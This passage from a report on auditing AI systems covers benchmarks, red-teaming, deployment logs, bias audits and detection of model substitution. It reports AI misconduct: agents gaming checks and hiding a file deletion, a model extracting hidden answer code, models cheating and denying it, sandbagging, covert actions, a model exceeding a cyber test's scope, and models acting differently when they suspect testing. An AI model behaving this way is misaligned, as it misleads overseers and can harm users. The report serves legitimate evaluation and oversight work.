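| Benchmark | Gives every model the same fixed tasks | The model does better than others on these tasks |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Tries to get the model to complete tasks that would matter for severe risks | The model could not do them with the help it had |
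| Red-teaming | Attacks the model's safeguards and adapts to its responses | These attackers did not get through in the time they had |
| Simulated agent tasks | Gives the model tools and a realistic job in which it could misbehave | The model behaved well in these situations |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026, is a current example of benchmarking. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These scenarios are simulated agent tasks, so the categories in the table overlap.

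Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
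| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost reaching Gemini 4 Neon's score, which also has a margin of error. The results reliably separate a model that scores 4% from one that scores 60%, but they don't reliably rank models with similar scores. The ranking also depends on the property tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The tracker has no pass mark, so a buyer or auditor has to set one. Gray Swan pays for these public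 tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

METR's (2026) pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an audit for dangerous capabilities can depend on scoring. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version and access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR began to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. But METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

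An evaluator can treat runs in which the model cheated in three ways, and each has a drawback. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Leaving them out removes the tasks on which cheating was easiest. METR warns that its measurement for this model depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating, so a reader who sees only one number would miss the main finding.

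According to the UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. Red-teaming therefore measures how much effort an attack takes, and a report that the red team found no bypass means little unless it also states the hours and skills that went into the search.

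A low success rate per attempt can be misleading for the same reason. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, attackers broke the most resistant of 24 models on 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Simulated tasks test how a model behaves more than what it is able to do. In 2025, Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI on 26 evaluations of whether models act covertly, for instance by withholding information that matters to the task. After special training, the rate of covert behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and the experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, so the training may account for only part of the drop.

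A simulated test environment also has to be isolated from real systems. In a cyber test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI designed the test to measure the model's ability, but the runs also produced evidence about its conduct. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off, so the 9 in 43 figure isn't an estimate of what ordinary users would encounter.

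### How much access, data and compute an auditor needs

Auditors usually ask developers for more access to the model, and developers resist because they want to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far data and compute can replace access. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that is meant to predict the correct verdict from information about the audited model. They varied how much of the model's internals the probe had access to, how many queries it had to work with (data), and how large it was (compute).

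Access ran from the model's final output, through its numerical confidence in that output, to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of calculation. The probes had three audit tasks:

- estimate how far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups of people, a common measure of fairness, in 1,650 small models
- detect whether a developer had secretly returned the model's response to a different input, in 1,500 small models
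- detect whether a language model's reply was a lie, in four models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba

The table gives the improvement from each resource, measured as the reduction in the estimate's average error for fairness and as the increase in AUROC for the two detection tasks. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen manipulated or lying response above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

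| Task | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10, with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulated responses | 0.08 from the confidence score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, 0.05 from the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | 0.13 from the last hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further one | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

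Data and compute therefore helped most with fairness, while access helped most with manipulation and lies. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it. Probes given only final outputs stayed at 0.5 on manipulated responses however much data they had, because the substituted response looked plausible by itself.

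More transcripts could partly replace access to hidden layers. In detecting lies, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. Both together gave 0.98. By the same logic, an auditor who wants to measure how often the telephone model gives false answers should probably negotiate for more questions before asking for access to its internals. An auditor who suspects that the model knowingly misleads customers has a good case for seeing at least one layer.

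The lie detectors, however, were trained on models that had been told to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lie, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind it was close to chance, and more access made it slightly worse. This is a serious weakness because an auditor seldom knows in advance which kind of lie to look for. The small models in the other two tasks had only five input features each, so those figures may not carry over to a frontier model. The study is a useful guide to which resource an auditor should ask for, but it doesn't give a minimum number of queries to write into a contract.

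### How a good score can mislead

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that would get 80% of new questions right scores about 85% if it has memorised 30% of the test and gets 98% of that part right. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems, after finding that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. Private questions reduce the risk, but they stop being useful once a developer has seen them, and an auditor who tests through the developer's service sends the developer every question.

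Even with new questions, a test may not measure what it is meant to measure, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. OpenAI also examined 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, making models look worse than they were. Cheating makes them look better, and a "coding score" then partly measures skill at fooling the checker. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in AISI's cyber tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The auditor therefore has to read a sample of the successful runs, because the score doesn't show cheating and the model may not admit it.

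Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model may fail a dangerous task because testers gave it poor instructions, inadequate tools or too few attempts. It might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging on models that underperformed on purpose. Two kinds of extra training failed to bring out the hidden ability, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*. These cases were artificial, and sandbagging that arose by itself could be easier or harder to detect. An auditor shouldn't treat a low score as the limit of a model's ability without describing how hard the testers tried to elicit it.

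A developer can also enter one model in a public ranking and release another. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version for conversation and labelled it as experimental. The version that the public could download came 32nd when LMArena ranked it, so anyone who chose Maverick for its high rank would have got a different model from the one that earned it. An auditor can prevent this only by recording which exact version earned the score and asking how many variants the developer tried first.

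### Evaluation awareness

Evaluators currently worry most about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, its score overstates its safety. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

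A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and then reject it, or behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% does not mean that the model behaved falsely in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own measure is closer to what an auditor needs, because it is based on internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the results as 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair because readers who lack such an estimate have reason to trust the score less but no way to correct it.

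A safety evaluation can overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the evaluation's purpose raised the score substantially if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it substantially if it was wrong. This suggests that a model's score depends more on what it thinks the test rewards than on whether it suspects it is being tested. The evaluations all came from one developer, so other safety scores may not be too low.

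Anthropic, the developer, and AISI, an outside tester, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the cyber incident. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Scores alone can't settle this, since either explanation would produce the same good score.

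Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. A developer might argue that a model that harmed someone in a test knew the victim was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined that defence by recreating an incident involving Mythos 5 in simulations. The model often concluded that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

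An auditor can report runs with and without signs of test awareness separately, but this may leave few runs without them. If 960 of 1,000 runs show awareness, only 40 remain. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such runs could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. Those 40 may also come from unusually simple scenarios. Building tests from real conversations makes them harder to recognise. An auditor can also compare test results with logs from live use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, to measure the difference directly.

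Sorting runs this way also works only if awareness leaves a trace. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let outsiders follow what a model is doing are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Access to the model's internals may therefore become more important for this part of an audit, even when outputs alone are enough to measure a plain error rate.

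### What a model audit finds, and where its view ends

Despite these problems, only a test can expose a false performance figure when the documents show nothing wrong. Testing Workado's detector of AI-written text on 400 ordinary texts would have measured its 53% accuracy to within about five percentage points, more than enough to refute the advertised 98%. A model auditor could also have asked the telephone company's model about cancellation terms and counted the terms it invented.

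A model auditor does not see the surrounding product, such as the telephone company's instructions and price lists. Tests of a single agent also cannot capture the effects that arise when a product combines several. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low score on Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark would therefore be weak evidence about a team of agents that can read each other's work.

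A model test also misses internal use before release, which an auditor can examine only through logs and interviews, and its result applies only to the version tested. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. An auditor can't assume that AISI's findings on Mythos 5 apply to Mythos 5.1. Even when the version number matches, the model auditor has normally tested a copy that the developer provided, through a connection that the developer controls, so checking whether customers receive the same model is the deployment auditor's job.

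## Auditing behaviour in deployment

A deployment auditor examines the answers the telephone company's chatbot gives customers on the website this month, whichever model produces them. The auditor can collect evidence in four ways, which differ mainly in how much cooperation they need from the company.

| Source of evidence | Access needed | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the live product | An ordinary customer account | What does the product do when a customer asks this? |
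| Logs of real use | An agreement with the company, including privacy rules | How often does a failure happen in ordinary use? |
| Outcomes for affected people | Decisions, linked to the people they concern | Which groups come off worse? |
| Complaints and incidents | Complaint files, incident records, contact with those affected | Which failures did nobody think to test for? |

Auditors of deployed systems can find harm that arises only in context, safeguards that no longer work, and products that have changed since their last audit.

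### Querying the live product

The auditor starts with questions whose correct answers are known, here from the contract terms in force that day. They open ordinary customer accounts and spread the questions over different days and hours, because a company may handle requests differently when its service is busy. They save each answer with the time and any version information on the page, and score it by a rule they set beforehand. If the company says a person reviews suspicious conversations, the auditor can hold a suspicious conversation and ask to see the review.

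This method needs the least cooperation, and the company can't choose the evidence. But the auditor doesn't see the chatbot's instructions or price lists, and still needs the company's consent for some tests, for example if the chatbot can issue real refunds or the website's terms forbid automated queries.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this method on unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three. They sent the same questions, with the same settings, to each reseller and to the official service, and averaged the results of three rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

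The safety results differed in both directions. Under one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official service had a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resellers scored about 0.67. Under another attack on GPT-5 mini, one reseller scored twice as high as the official service. The comparison with the official service was essential because an auditor who tested only the resellers might have reported the 0.67 as a good result for Gemini. The three resellers were popular services in an unregulated market, so their results don't indicate how often established cloud companies deliver something other than what they advertise.

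### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* questions with no harmful answers, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*. If one answer were harmful, the auditor would need about 470 questions in total to keep the upper limit at 1%.

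| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 300 trials | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | about 300,000 |

A test of 300 questions would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. But if the chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month, that failure would affect about five customers in that time. Reading 30,000 test conversations to look for it, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours.

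The auditor can reduce the number of trials needed by testing where failures are likely. Suppose the chatbot fails only on contracts signed before 2020, which come up in 2% of conversations, and gets those wrong once in 200 times. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but an auditor who asks only about old contracts needs about 600 trials. The auditor must first suspect that old contracts are a problem, and complaints are a good source of such leads. The result applies only to old contracts, so the report can't present it as a rate for all customers.

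All these figures assume that the product stays the same during the test and that the trials are independent. If the company changes the chatbot's instructions twice during a three-month test, an auditor who pools 100 questions from each month is combining three small tests of different products.

### Reading logs under agreement

Logs contain far more trials than an auditor could run, and the questions come from real customers. The auditor and the telephone company first agree on the period, the fields in each record and how to protect personal data, for example by removing names or reading the records on the company's premises. The auditor then checks that the log is complete, because an auditee can edit logs just as it can forge other records. The model developer bills the company for its use of the model, so the developer's invoices provide an independent figure to compare with the log.

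Next the auditor draws a random sample, has two people score part of it independently and estimates the failure rate. For rare failures, the auditor can use another AI model to screen the whole log. Suppose six months of logs contain 300,000 conversations, 30 of them with harmful answers. If the screen catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags about 3,000 conversations, 27 of them harmful. Reading those takes about 100 hours, compared with 10,000 for the whole log. The auditor can't check the 90% figure by sampling the unflagged conversations, because only three of the nearly 297,000 are harmful. They have to plant known harmful answers in the log and count how many the screen finds.

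An auditor can check whether a model audit's results hold for the product by comparing them with the product's conversation log, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The auditor takes a scenario from the test, finds similar conversations in the log and scores both by the same rule.

Logs also leave out some information, which auditors can't recover by sampling more of them. They record what the chatbot told a customer about cancelling, but usually not whether the customer then paid for a contract they could have left.

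### Measuring outcomes: New York City's Local Law 144

To measure outcomes, an auditor collects the decisions a product led to, links them to the characteristics of the people affected and compares groups. The company using the product may be the only one with the necessary data, and companies often don't record characteristics such as ethnicity. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, made one such comparison mandatory.

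If the telephone company uses software to select applicants for its call centre in New York, an independent auditor must calculate each year the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
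|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 180 | 22.5% | 0.75 |

If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The telephone company could publish its ratio of 0.75, keep using the tool and still comply with the audit requirement, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

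A ratio based on a small sample can also look more precise than it is. If only 40 women had applied and the tool had selected nine, the rate would still be 22.5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 38%. The true ratio could then be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.25. The calculation also doesn't cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact" study instead of "bias audit" because the calculation captures only one type of bias.

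*Null Compliance* also found that few of the employers it checked had posted an audit. That finding is now dated, but the difficulty of interpreting it remains. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that decides its recruiters give other factors more weight has no audit to publish, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that is breaking the law.

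At least 116 bias audits were public by early November 2024. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, DLA Piper reports. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted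 the results.

The 17 are potential violations, so the department wasn't necessarily wrong 16 times. But the difference is large enough to suggest that its check was superficial, and the review found that the department had rarely used its own investigative procedures or the city's technical experts. All 32 companies had published an audit, so this part of the review gives no estimate of how many employers should have published one but didn't.

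A published bias audit is therefore only a starting point for a buyer of hiring software. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law. The buyer should also ask whose applicants are in the data, because a vendor's audit may combine data from several employers, which can hide a poor ratio at one of them.

### Following complaints and incidents

Here the auditor starts with a failure that someone has already noticed. They collect complaints about the chatbot from every channel, including those that staff filed under "billing", and find the matching conversations in the logs. They try to reproduce the failure in the same version of the chatbot, search for other customers with the same problem and ask what the company changed shortly before the failure. Some weeks later they check whether the company's fix still works. This requires complaint files, logs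 and often the customers' consent.

Järviniemi and colleagues took a similar approach when they used simulations to recreate an incident with Claude Mythos 5. An auditor of a consumer product will usually have less dramatic incidents to work from, but even a few complaints can point to a failure, such as the one with old contracts, that a random sample would miss.

Complaints don't give a failure rate, however. Twelve complaints in a month with 50,000 conversations could mean 12 failures or several hundred, because many customers never notice that an answer was wrong. Rejected job applicants have even less information, because they don't see how the software scored the other applicants.

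An auditor should also test whether complaints arrive. The Comptroller's staff did this by calling 311, New York's telephone line for city services, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt add that one operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The city's system also failed to record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

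The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better tracking of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up other processes for finding violations. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

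### Configuration drift

A product's behaviour can change even if nobody releases a new version. The telephone company may edit the chatbot's instructions or price lists, connect a new tool or loosen a filter. The model's developer may update the model or the software that runs it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls unintended changes in a hosted model "behavioral drift" and notes that they can occur while the customer's software keeps sending requests to the same address. It mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests and a fault that inserted stray characters into answers.

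Changing a chatbot's instructions can greatly affect its behaviour, even if the underlying model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A model audit from the week before would still have been correct about the model, but it would not have helped those users because the instructions changed afterwards.

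Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect changes in hosted models. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and some services return the probabilities of the most likely ones. The researchers sent a single letter, "x", to 189 access points (endpoints) from ten providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares the averages from two periods, then shuffles the replies between the periods many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than almost all of the recalculated ones, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

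The method flagged 37 likely changes on 29 of the endpoints. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of additional training. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods tested. The method's main limit is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works without them. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two replies, so that even a small change in the model shifts the split. This method ran on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

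Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day, has a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this by adding up the evidence from a fixed set of prompts over time, using a statistic that stays valid no matter when the auditor stops testing.

All of these methods detect a change, but not whether it did harm. A new graphics chip can trigger an alarm, while an outdated price list at the telephone company triggers none because the model hasn't changed. An alarm is best used as a reason to repeat the questions from the last audit.

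### Testing whether the served model is the audited one

Model substitution occurs when a provider charges for one model and answers with another. The provider can save money by using a smaller model or a quantised one, which is a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely. It may also redirect requests to another model at busy times without intending to deceive.

Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that one line of instructions could make models give a false name. Even without such an instruction, models could usually identify only their family and developer. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of quantised (compressed) models from that of the originals had an accuracy of around 50%, no better than chance. Benchmarks did little better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters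 scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.84%. A statistical comparison of many answers worked on some larger models, but lost its statistical power if the provider used the quantised copy for only a fifth of requests.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with fingerprinting, which compares the replies to a set of chosen prompts with a database of known models. They applied it to 24 combinations of reseller and model. In 11 of them, the fingerprint matched a different model from the advertised one, and in three more it was unusually far from the official version's.

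Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on six of their own endpoints, whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of decisions and missed substitutions in 5%. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false positive on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11. Individual results are less certain. Two of the 11 mismatches pointed to a more expensive model (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini), so saving money is an unlikely motive in those cases. The researchers therefore treat such results as evidence of substitution rather than proof, and draw no conclusion about intent.

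*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the harder case in which a provider uses a different model for only some replies. The auditor runs the advertised model on their own computer and measures how surprising each of the provider's replies would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make the whole batch of replies more or less surprising, so the method adjusts for that shift before counting the replies that still stand out.

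With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in provider charges, the method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When the researchers replaced 10% of the replies, it detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of settings and substitute. It never detected the mixture in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, from the developer's own platform. When they replaced a quarter of the replies in that case, it detected the mixture only 7% of the time.

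API-TAIL requires a copy of the advertised model, so an auditor can use it for models with downloadable weights but not for GPT-6.2 or Claude. It also treats some differences in numerical precision as legitimate, so the auditor and the commissioner have to decide beforehand whether a compressed version counts as the audited model. If the model audit tested only the uncompressed version, it would be safer not to count the compressed one, and to repeat some of the tests on it.

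The telephone company's chatbot adds another difficulty, because the company's instructions change how the model writes. An auditor could separate the possible causes as follows:

1. Take the exact version from the model audit report and compare it with the version that the telephone company's software requests.
2. Send a fixed set of questions through the telephone company's connection to the developer, but without its instructions. Compare the replies with those from the version in the model audit.
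3. Send the same questions to the chatbot on the website and compare the replies with those from the previous deployment audit.
4. Repeat both comparisons at irregular times.

A difference in step 2 points to a change by the developer or the company hosting the model. If only step 3 shows a difference, the telephone company probably made the change. An auditor who has only the chat window can't do step 2. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes such limited access as typical for outside auditors, and tries to identify the model from the summaries of its reasoning that some services display.

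Stronger proof of which model is running would have to come from the hardware. Some processors have a protected area that can produce a signed record of the software and model running inside it. An auditor can check this record instead of inferring the model from the style of its answers, but the provider has to offer the feature and the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. In tests by Cai and colleagues, using the feature reduced a server's token throughput by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once.

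### AIUC-1: certification with quarterly retesting

According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires a company to have third parties test its agent at least every three months. The tests cover harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice, bias and deception, and outputs outside the agent's intended task. The company also needs safeguards against unreliable answers, a way to flag risky outputs for human review and a way for users to give feedback. The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells a customer service agent.

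The process starts with choosing an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks and that AIUC's own team looks for gaps, then works with the company to close them. An accredited auditor collects evidence on the controls and writes the report. AIUC carries out the technical tests and also accredits the auditors.

AIUC writes the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their agents and approves the auditors, so a buyer can't rely on the separation of advice and certification that ISO rules require. Each role is useful, and there may be few others who can fill them while the standard is new. The company seeking certification also chooses which agent to submit. If the telephone company gets a certificate for the agent that answers questions about bills, that certificate doesn't cover the agent that issues refunds.

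Drift can still go unnoticed between quarterly tests. A fault that appears at a random moment will exist for about six weeks on average before the next test, or roughly 75,000 conversations at 50,000 a month. Four quarterly tests of 300 trials each, without a failure, would put the failure rate below 0.25% only if the agent had stayed the same all year, and auditors retest because it may have changed.

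In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a pairing of AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A buyer still has to check that both parts cover the same system and period. The SOC 2 report might cover the company's hosting service from January to June, while the latest technical test covered an agent that went live in August.

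### What evidence from use can't establish

Evidence from use rarely identifies the cause of an error. Suppose the chatbot quotes last year's price. Someone may have uploaded an old list, the model may have ignored the new one, or the website may have stored an earlier answer and shown it again. The customer sees the same wrong price in each case. To find the cause, the auditor needs the configuration and the records of who changed it, which means using the methods of a governance audit.

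A deployment audit also can't begin before the product has users, except as a trial, so it misses any internal use of the model before release. Some harm appears too late for any audit period to cover. For example, customers might discover only at the end of a two-year contract that the chatbot misinformed them about renewal.

A company may also treat the auditor better than its customers, which is a separate problem from a model recognising a test. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise likely audit queries and use the advertised model only for those. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit because a warning could have changed what they delivered. They also caution that a service that passes the checks in one period may not stay consistent later.

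An auditor of the telephone company's chatbot can look for such treatment by comparing two samples. Suppose the auditor asks 300 questions about cancellation from their own accounts and finds three false answers, but finds 18 in a random sample of 300 customer conversations on the same subject. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The company may have recognised the auditor's accounts, or the auditor's questions may have been easier. To find out, the auditor can ask the chatbot the customers' questions, word for word, from a new account.

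## Setting the auditor's access, independence and degree of assurance

Much of what an audit can find depends on terms the parties settle before the work begins. For example, an auditor can compare test questions with real customer conversations only if the telephone company has agreed to hand over its logs. An auditor who learns halfway through that a crucial record is off limits has little power to change the terms.

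### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 for audits of frontier developers. Accountants usually distinguish only "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, whereas the AALs specify what the auditor checked and what they took on trust. A high level doesn't mean the developer is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

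| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
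| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
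| AAL-3 (high) | All models, including their internals; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentations | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supplies |
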